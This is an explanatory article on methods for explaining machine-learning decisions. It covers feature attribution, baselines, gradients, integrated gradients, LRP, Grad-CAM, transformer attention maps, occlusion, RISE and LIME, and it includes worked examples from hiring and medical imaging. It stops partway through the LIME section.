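# Saliency maps and other explanations of AI decisions: how they work, where they fail, and why most deployed systems give none

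## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many of these models are classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a chest X-ray or a job application, and return a number for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia" or "suitable candidate". To build a classifier, engineers give a training algorithm many examples with the correct answers, rather than writing rules by hand. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs fit those answers.

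A model outputs a score, and often the user gets nothing else. A radiology program may return "82% likelihood of malignancy". The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) likens this to a pathology report that consists of the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%", which is too little to go on for many serious decisions. Some products give even less. HealthPNX, which screens chest X-rays, only notifies the radiologist that a case may deserve an early look. It does not mark any spot on the image, according to the regulatory summary that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The US definition of this class of triage software, which Innolitics also reproduces, contains the same limit.

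Seeing inside a model does not explain its decision. For *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an image classifier on 1.2 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Its last layer alone has about four million weights, connecting 4,096 intermediate values to each class. Each weight multiplies one of those values. No single weight stands for "shadow in the lower left lung". Whatever such a network learns about shadows is spread over many weights, each of which also takes part in other calculations. A person with full access could recompute the score exactly and still have no reason to give a patient. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for a model like this, which is too complicated for any human to comprehend, and for a formula that a company keeps secret,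 however simple it may be.

### A score that splits exactly

Some models are easy to explain. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by the formula 2 × years of experience + 3 × test result. Experience and test result are the features, the pieces of the input that enter the calculation (in an image the features are usually pixels, in a text words). An applicant with 4 years of experience and a test result of 5 scores 8 + 15 = 23, so experience contributed 8 points and the test 15. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats this as the natural way to explain a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights 2 and 3 describe the model as a whole. A feature attribution is any method that explains a single score by giving each feature a number for its share, like the 8 and 15 here.

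Those 8 points for experience are measured against an imaginary applicant with no experience and a test result of zero. A recruiter would more likely want to know why this person scored above or below the average applicant, and that comparison changes the figures. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the general rule that a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its value in the reference case.

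| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution against zero | Contribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (years) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| Test result | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 | +6 |
| Model score | | 23 | 21 | 23 | +2 |

Experience helped this applicant when measured against zero but hurt when measured against the average. Both columns are correct, and each adds up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, a property called completeness. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, to the prediction for an input *x* relative to a reference input *x′*, called the baseline. They argue that people who blame an outcome on something are already comparing that outcome with what would have happened without it.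 For photographs, they use a black image to represent the absence of everything. Other common baselines are the average of the data and a blurred copy of the picture.

### What happens when features interact

The sums in the table work because a year of experience adds two points whatever the test result. If the employer instead multiplies experience by the test result, the same applicant scores 20. Starting from a baseline of zero for both features, raising experience to 4 leaves the score at zero. Raising the test result to 5 then brings the score to 20, so the test seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, experience gets all of it. The 20 points come from the two features together, and splitting them 10 and 10 relies on a convention about fairness that is not in the formula.

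Statisticians say two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Butler and colleagues mention a model of bicycle rentals in which wind might matter more or less depending on the temperature. Decision trees are models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that when a tree has learned an interaction, the contribution that the popular method SHAP assigns to one feature includes a term that depends on the other. SHAP can therefore assign different contributions to experience for two applicants who both have four years of it, which cannot happen in a linear model with a single baseline.

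The choice of baseline also matters more than before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. A standard method credits each feature with one half when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives the second feature all the credit, although the model and its prediction are the same.

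Two models that behave differently can receive the same attributions. Suppose one model multiplies two features and another adds half of one to half of the other. When both features equal one and the baseline is zero, each feature receives an attribution of one half in both models. But if the second feature drops to zero, the adding model returns one half and the multiplying model returns zero. Butler and colleagues therefore argue that attributions alone do not reveal an interaction, and they also attribute the score to pairs of features. This is manageable for the six features in their house-price example, where distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude act jointly. It is much harder for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

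Pixels interact heavily in image networks, since one pixel means little without its neighbours. Many explanation methods therefore use the gradient as a local substitute for the linear formula. The gradient for one feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes very slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient for that pixel is 5.

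In the employer's original formula, the gradients are the weights, 2 and 3, for every applicant. In the multiplied version, the gradient for experience equals the test result, so it is 5 for this applicant and 1 for somebody who scored 1 on the test. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to approximate a deep network by a linear formula that holds only near one image. They then drew the size of each pixel's gradient as a picture. Such a picture, called a saliency map or heatmap, shows the feature attribution for an image as colour or brightness at each pixel's position. Later methods such as Grad-CAM compute the values differently but present them in the same form.

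### Explanations added afterwards, and explanations that look right

A saliency map is a post hoc explanation, because a separate procedure computes it after training has finished. The employer's linear formula has a built-in explanation, because the terms that make up the score also explain it. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide the field by this distinction. They observe that developers often choose an opaque model because it performs better on their data, takes less human effort to prepare or is available off the shelf, which leaves a post hoc method as the only option. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it somewhat ironic that this addresses the complexity of one algorithm by adding another complicated algorithm.

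The wish for explanations is much older than these methods. Martens and colleagues trace it to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could show the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to put whatever a machine learns into ordinary language. In the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks, and a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, later popularized the name "explainable AI".

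When a procedure separate from the model produces an explanation, the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to keep faithfulness separate from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They illustrate the difference with an invented text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this heatmap than without it, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the heatmap would always misrepresent what the model relied on.

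A radiology model may depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A faithful heatmap will then look absurd to the radiologist, which is a useful warning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that it is worse when the heatmap covers the lesion but the model relied on something else, because nobody can tell that heatmap from a faithful one by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the same fact that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, since people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They think the faithfulness of built-in explanations also has to be verified. Some researchers, for example, had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much of each word certain networks blend in,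 as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

### Which inputs, why, and whether the answer is right

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know which part of the input mattered, why it mattered, and whether the answer is right. A list of feature scores can show at most the first. Some classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays have turned out to rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A faithful heatmap for such a model highlights the tube, but it doesn't show why the tube mattered. That reason lies in hospital practice, since most patients with tubes in the training images had already been diagnosed. The heatmap also doesn't show whether the answer is right, which depends on the lung. The model may well be right about a treated patient, but it is liable to miss the collapse in an untreated patient, who has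 no tube and most needs the diagnosis.

A saliency map can highlight a sensible region without explaining why the model made its decision. Rudin reproduces a picture of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same. They show which pixels are relevant but not what the network did with them. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that a highlighted segment of a heart trace does not show that an algorithm follows established heart physiology. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example from hiring. If a model puts weight on an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance in the data, or it may be using the attribute to cancel out a distortion in some other feature. The attribution looks alike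 in both cases, though a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

The word "why" is also ambiguous. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An explanation method can at best answer the first question, because it describes the model, and a model can predict well from features that merely correlate with the true causes.

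Whether a decision was right has to be checked against evidence outside the explanation, such as a biopsy or how the person later does in the job. The model's score indicates how strongly the model favours an answer, not how reliable that answer is, so a model can return 94% and be wrong. An explanation can help expose an error, as in the chest drain example, but Rudin notes that saliency maps could look the same for every label even if the model were always wrong.

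### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Developers want explanations that help them find faults in the model. They look for features it should not be using, and they repair the training data or remove inputs that contribute nothing. A surprising heatmap is more useful to them than a reassuring one, and they can work with a long technical list.

A clinician or recruiter has to decide how far to follow the model in a single case. Liao and Varshney point out that the same doctor needs an overview of the system while learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's risk score during treatment. When Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications, they collected more than 50 questions that users ask. Many were "why" and "why not" questions, but others were about the training data or how often the system is wrong, which heatmaps don't show.

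Patients and applicants may want to contest a decision or learn how to get a better one next time. For the second purpose, a counterfactual explanation fits best, because it describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected borrower who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when the useful fact is that another $200 of income would have been enough. The lender may prefer the list, because a sentence such as "above $3,000 you would have been approved" reveals its threshold. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI training need to know about systems that could make decisions about them, observes that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

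Regulators and auditors ask how the system behaves across many decisions, for instance whether sex or race unduly affects who gets hired. Managers choosing a product want to know whether it works and complies with the law. Haufe and colleagues compare the regulator's question with those of a physician who suspects the model uses a medically irrelevant feature and a developer who wants to delete unused features. They conclude that no single explanation can answer all three.

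So far, developers have been the main users of these explanations. The interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that explanations of individual predictions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and seldom to the people the models made decisions about.

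## Heatmaps computed from inside the network

Some heatmaps are computed from values inside the network, such as its gradients and the intermediate results of its layers. This requires access to the model itself, so a hospital that can only send images to a closed product and read the scores has to rely on the vendor for such a heatmap. Computing one often takes little more computation than making the prediction.

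### The plain gradient

A neural network computes its score layer by layer. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how fast the score changes with each value. Developers normally use it during training to adjust the weights. Simonyan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and continued the calculation back to the pixels. One backward pass gives the gradient of the chosen class score for every pixel. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so they used the largest of its three gradients, ignoring sign.

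"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used gradient maps to enter a competition for drawing boxes around objects, on the expectation that pixels with large gradients would lie on the object. The network had learned only from labels such as "dog", not from where the dog was. With five guesses allowed per image, its boxes were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had learned from marked locations. The gradients clearly carry some information about position.

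One practical reason to ignore the sign, given in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), is that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although the ball matters equally in both pictures. The paper also reports that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the software caps those values, for example at the 99th percentile, the heatmap can be almost entirely black. Programs that handle signs and large values differently can therefore draw quite different heatmaps from the same gradients.

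### Averaging over noisy copies

Raw gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the network might really depend on those pixels or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. They gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice and tracked the gradient of one pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient swung sharply up and down. Its value at the original photograph was therefore partly accidental.

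Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the copies' gradient maps. If one pixel has gradients of 9, −4, 6, 1 and 3 in five noisy copies, its smoothed value is 3. They got the best maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The output is still one value per pixel, but computing it takes about 50 backward passes.

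Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. That is evidence of plausibility, but a smoother map would be less faithful if the network did depend on scattered pixels, and they say that nobody can tell in advance whether it does. SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own, because a noisy copy can contain impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that the share of noise from this source can reach 12.6%.

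### Integrated gradients and the flat part of the curve

Averaging does not help when the gradient is zero for every input near the image. Suppose the score depends on one feature through the function f(x) = min(x, 1). The score rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. This is called saturation. A network that is already certain of a diagnosis can behave this way, since further evidence barely changes the score.

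The score is 1 at an input of x = 2 and 0 at a baseline of x = 0, so the feature accounts for the whole difference. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and a gradient map would leave the feature blank. SmoothGrad also gives 0 if the noisy copies lie between, say, 1.7 and 2.3, because the curve is flat over that range.

Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to argue against plain gradients. Their own method, integrated gradients, takes an image and a baseline, and moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved:

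IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model score, x the input, x′ the baseline and i the feature, while α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the feature moves by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the score.

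Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the five gradients are 1 and the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%. Developers can use completeness to check the approximation, adding points if the attributions do not add up to the change in score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness also gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. A value of 0.3 represents a contribution of 0.3 to the change in score, whereas a plain gradient is only a rate of change.

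Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit among features. When the employer multiplies experience by the test result, integrated gradients splits the 20 points equally, but a path that raised one feature after the other would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values.

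The choice of baseline also affects the heatmap. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that scores close to zero, as a black image usually does. But integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Those methods can never highlight a black ball, even when the network correctly recognizes it. Chest X-rays show air as dark, so a black baseline could give very little credit to the air around a collapsed lung even if the network depended on it.

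Integrated gradients has been useful for examining models in detail. In a photograph of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. In a chemistry model, they found that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined its inputs.

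### Sharing out the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also tries to measure a pixel's overall contribution instead of the local rate of change. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, which divide their shares among the units below them, and so on down to the pixels. In the simplest version, a unit whose two inputs added 6 and 4 to its total passes 60% of its share to the first and 40% to the second. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, call the central requirement conservation, meaning that the shares must add up to the score at every layer. The final heatmap therefore breaks down the score instead of only ranking the pixels.

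LRP needs only one backward pass, but its result depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that return the same score for every input. For positive inputs, both compute x₁ − 1 − x₂ and replace a negative result with 0. One subtracts the 1 in its final sum, and the other subtracts it from x₁ at the start. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1.

In the network with the late subtraction, the two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final sum. Dividing the score of 1 in that proportion gives them 1.5 and −0.5. In the other network, x₁ contributes 2 instead of 3, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. A developer studying one network may not mind the difference, since the two networks calculate the score differently. The difference is harder to defend to a job applicant, who would have received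 the same score from either network but a different explanation.

LRP also needs a suitable rule for each type of layer. That was manageable while most image networks used the same few types.

### Grad-CAM

Some pixel-level methods also produce nearly the same picture for every class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces very sharp pictures by discarding negative values on the way back. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost identical.

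Selvaraju and colleagues' alternative works backward from the network's output but stops before it reaches the pixels. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger structures such as parts of objects, but the grids are coarser in later layers. The method stops at the last convolutional layer, which they considered the best compromise between meaningful patterns and precise positions.

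An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), had already used these maps. It worked only for networks that average each of the last feature maps to a single number and pass those numbers straight to the classifier, whose weights then show how much each map matters. Developers had to rebuild and retrain any other network, and in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues this raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM replaces the classifier's weights with averaged gradients, so it needs no retraining. It has five steps:

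1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen class score for every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients within each map. The average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the maps cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with 0 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

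Suppose a network that scores X-rays for pneumonia has only two feature maps in its last layer, each with 2 × 2 cells.

| Cell | Map A | Map B | Gradient, A | Gradient, B | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |

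Averaging the gradients gives map A a weight of 0.5 and map B a weight of −1. The top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 2, and the top right cell gets 0.5 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3. The enlarged heatmap has a bright area at the top left and a fainter one at the bottom right.

The top right and bottom left cells look the same in the finished heatmap, although the top right cell was strong evidence against pneumonia and the bottom left was neutral. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. To show the evidence against a class, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map.

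Grad-CAM lacks completeness. The cells in the example add up to 3, which has no fixed relation to the pneumonia score. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe Grad-CAM as one of the most common attribution tools for image networks, but a heuristic without solid theoretical backing. They found that Grad-CAM maps tended to be more faithful for networks trained to place similar images close together in their internal representation than for networks with standard training.

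The original evidence for Grad-CAM varied in strength. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation but still low. They also multiplied the two kinds of map together to get a sharp picture limited to the right region. Forty-three online workers could tell which of two objects a combined map was for in 61% of cases, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone.

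Their most practical result came from a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, which was right on 82% of new images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They included more female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. A bright area over the face was enough to raise the suspicion of gender bias, so the heatmaps didn't have to be precise.

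### Why small lesions blur

Many networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels and end with feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so the heatmap is 49 numbers stretched over 50,176 pixels. Each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which is often too coarse for medical images.

If the image shows a chest 35 cm across, each cell is 5 cm wide. A 1 cm nodule is about 6 pixels wide and fills only a few per cent of the cell's area. Grad-CAM can mark the cell but cannot show where in it the nodule is. Enlarging the map makes this worse by blending each cell into its neighbours, so a single bright cell spreads softly across 64 pixels, or 10 cm. The software creates the appearance of fine detail by filling in values between a few coarse cells.

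The averaging in step 3 also loses information. In the 2 × 2 example, map A had a gradient of 0.8 at the top left and 0.4 at the bottom right, but Grad-CAM used 0.5 for both. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient. The top left cell then gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the bottom right gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the top left is four times as bright instead of twice. The two methods agree if the network averages each map directly after the last convolutional layer, as the widely used ResNet does, because all cells of a map then have the same gradient.

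### A refinement for small targets

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The method puts the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the table into patterns ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest few. Each cell still has its own weights, as in HiResCAM, but without the weaker patterns. The method also adds a heatmap from an earlier layer, which has 30 × 30 cells for the paper's brain scans, compared with 8 × 8 in the last layer.

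They tested this on 859 MRI slices in which experts had outlined the tumours. The table shows how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour, first for all tumours and then for pituitary tumours, which are the smallest. The last column compares the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the tumour with the share an evenly coloured map would have there.

| Method | Peak inside tumour, all | Peak inside tumour, pituitary | Concentration (even map = 1) |
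|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 1.3% | 1.65 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 5.7% | 2.02 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 12.3% | 1.67 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 43.3% | 27.7% | 2.31 |

The pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell in the last layer. The peak of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell, so a tumour that falls between the centres cannot contain the peak, whatever the weights. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that the last layer is enough on its own only once a target covers about four cells, two in each direction. On ordinary photographs, adding the finer layer improved the hit rate by 21 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but by only 1 point for those covering more than a third. The method takes about 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

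That is a large improvement for small tumours, but the peak still missed the tumour in more than half of the images, even though the classifier was right 97.9% of the time. Some of these misses may correctly show what the classifier used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that it may recognize gliomas, which spread into the surrounding tissue, partly by the swelling outside the outlined area. A heatmap that stayed inside the outline would then score better but explain the model less well. A method can also locate tumours well but explain the model poorly. LayerCAM came second in locating tumours, but its maps hardly changed after the researchers randomized the classifier's final layer.

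### What changes with vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers. The original design cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, and later reads the answer from it. In each layer, every token takes in information from all the others, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1.

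Grad-CAM was built for feature maps whose values correspond to positions in the image. To use it on a transformer, developers take the patch tokens of a late layer, arrange them back into a grid and treat each dimension of the token vectors, taken across the grid, as a feature map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including a convolutional one, and found that the ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

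Attention weights are simpler to obtain, since the network already computes them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes the common practice of drawing the last layer's attention from the class token to each patch as a heatmap. This shows where the class token took information from, but not how that information affected the score. Suppose one patch gets 60% of the attention and passes on information that has no effect on the pneumonia score. Another gets 10% and passes on information that would raise the score by 20 points if it got all the attention. The first patch contributes 0 points and the second contributes 2, but the heatmap highlights the first.

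An attention map is also the same for "pneumonia" as for "fracture", because the network computes its attention weights before it produces any class scores. Information can bypass attention, too. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about language networks that combined attention with a memory, where a word could affect the output through the memory alone. In a transformer, every token also carries its own content past the attention step. By the last layer, a token no longer represents just its own patch, because it has taken in information from other patches in every earlier layer.

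Attention rollout tries to follow that mixing through the whole network. It updates a table R, which records how much each token draws on each original patch, once per layer:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}

A_L contains the attention weights of layer L, averaged over the sets that run in parallel. I is the identity matrix, representing the content that each token keeps, and the factor ½ gives attention and kept content equal weight. The heatmap is the row of the final table that belongs to the class token. If the class token draws on patch 7 in the last layer, and patch 7 drew heavily on patch 30 in an earlier layer, the heatmap gives patch 30 some of the weight. But the equal split is an assumption, and rollout still does not account for what the tokens contain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes it as supported by experience and not by theory.

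Rollout can still beat Grad-CAM. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares them on the same small vision transformer by deleting the highlighted pixels first and tracking the network's score, so a lower result is better. Rollout got 0.211, last-layer attention 0.367 and Grad-CAM 0.492. On another set of images, showing manufactured objects, rollout got 0.770 and lost to a method that masks parts of the input. The study's explanation is that the attention patterns came from earlier, general training and only partly matched what the network used after its final training for the task.

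Later methods also use the class score, so their maps can differ between classes, unlike plain attention maps. Some weight each set of attention weights by its gradient for the chosen class before applying rollout, and others pass relevance back through the transformer, as *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes.

Many of these methods assume the original transformer design, but some newer designs restrict attention to small windows, merge patches between layers or replace the usual attention formula with one that needs less compute. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested seven transformers and could run rollout on only one. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's brightest point on EfficientViT, one of the designs that need less compute, fell on the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

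They also found a fault that the heatmap doesn't show. When they extended existing LRP rules to five of the newer networks, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew to several times the correct amount. The heatmaps still highlighted the object, so they would have passed a test of location. Their replacement, HiLRP, sorts the operations in these networks into four basic types and gives each type a rule that preserves the total.

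On EfficientViT, HiLRP's brightest point fell on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for competing methods. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because many test photographs show one large object in the middle. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues report that a fixed bright spot at the centre, placed without looking at the image, also scores close to the maximum on such collections.

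## Explaining a score by changing the input

A hospital that cannot look inside a model can still change the images it sends and see how the score changes. If covering the lower left lung cuts a pneumonia score from 80 to 30, the model probably relied on something there. Several explanation methods work this way. They need only inputs and scores, so the same program can explain a neural network, a set of decision trees or a formula that a vendor keeps secret. However, they require many queries, often thousands for one explanation.

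### Covering parts of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object or guessed from its surroundings. They used a technique called occlusion, sliding a grey square over photographs and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability fell sharply when the square covered the object. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the classifier answered "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

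Occlusion can also correct an impression formed by looking at a network's internal activations. In one photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response was reacting to the lettering on the car, but the score depended most on the wheel.

The map depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction on a 224 × 224 image, so the map takes 441 queries.

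Covering one place at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places. Suppose both lungs show pneumonia and either one is enough for a score of 80. Covering only the left lung doesn't change the score, and neither does covering only the right, so the map is blank over both.

RISE, a method from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoids this by covering many places at once. It draws a grid of 7 × 7 cells, keeps or blacks out each cell at random, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges and a small random shift. It then records the model's score for the masked image and repeats the process thousands of times. The value of a pixel λ is an average of the masks, weighted by the scores:

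S(λ) = 1/(E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, f is the model score, and E[M] is the average share of a pixel that the masks leave visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the value more simply as the mean score over all the masks that leave the pixel visible. This description is exact if the masks have hard edges.

In the example with two diseased lungs, suppose the score is 80 unless a mask hides both lungs, which happens a quarter of the time and lowers it to 10. Each lung then gets a value of 80, because the score is always 80 when that lung is visible. A patch of shoulder that doesn't affect the score gets 62.5, the average over all masks. Both lungs therefore stand out, but since even an irrelevant pixel gets a high value, only the differences between values within a map are informative, and a RISE value can't be read as a pixel's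 contribution to the score.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They chose coarse masks because masking each pixel independently would need far more samples, and because scattered pixel changes can make a network's score jump for no good reason. In a pixel-deletion test on ResNet50, where lower is better, their method, RISE, scored 0.108 and Grad-CAM scored 0.123. Some RISE maps were noisy, especially for photographs with objects of different sizes. One useful map, for a photograph of sheep, showed that the network had recognized the white sheep but mistaken the black one for a cow.

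All of these methods must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement also affects the score. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring creates fewer false shapes, but a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings, so the score hardly changes even if the model used that area.

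### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a method that also works for text and tables. LIME fits a small linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case. It first divides the input into pieces a person can recognize, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). It then removes random selections of pieces and records the model's score for each variation.

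Variations close to the original count for more. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance of variation z from the original and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. A variation at half that width has a weight of 0.78, and one at twice the width has a weight of 0.02. LIME looks for the linear formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

It also limits the formula to a fixed number of pieces, for example ten, so that a person can read it. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

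The range of variations used to fit the formula can change the explanation. Suppose an employer's model gives two points for each year of experience up to ten years and no additional points after that. For an applicant with nine years, a formula fitted to variations between eight and ten years gives experience a coefficient of 2. If the variations cover 0 to 20 years with equal weight, the coefficient is 1. The first coefficient describes how the model behaves close to the applicant, while the second is an average over a broad range. A recruiter who sees only one number cannot tell which kind it is.

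Two LIME runs with the same width can also produce different explanations, because LIME draws its variations at random. Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant 90 points. The program hides a feature by replacing its value with the average applicant's.

| Features the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Experience only | 60 |
| Test result only | 50 |
| Both | 90 |

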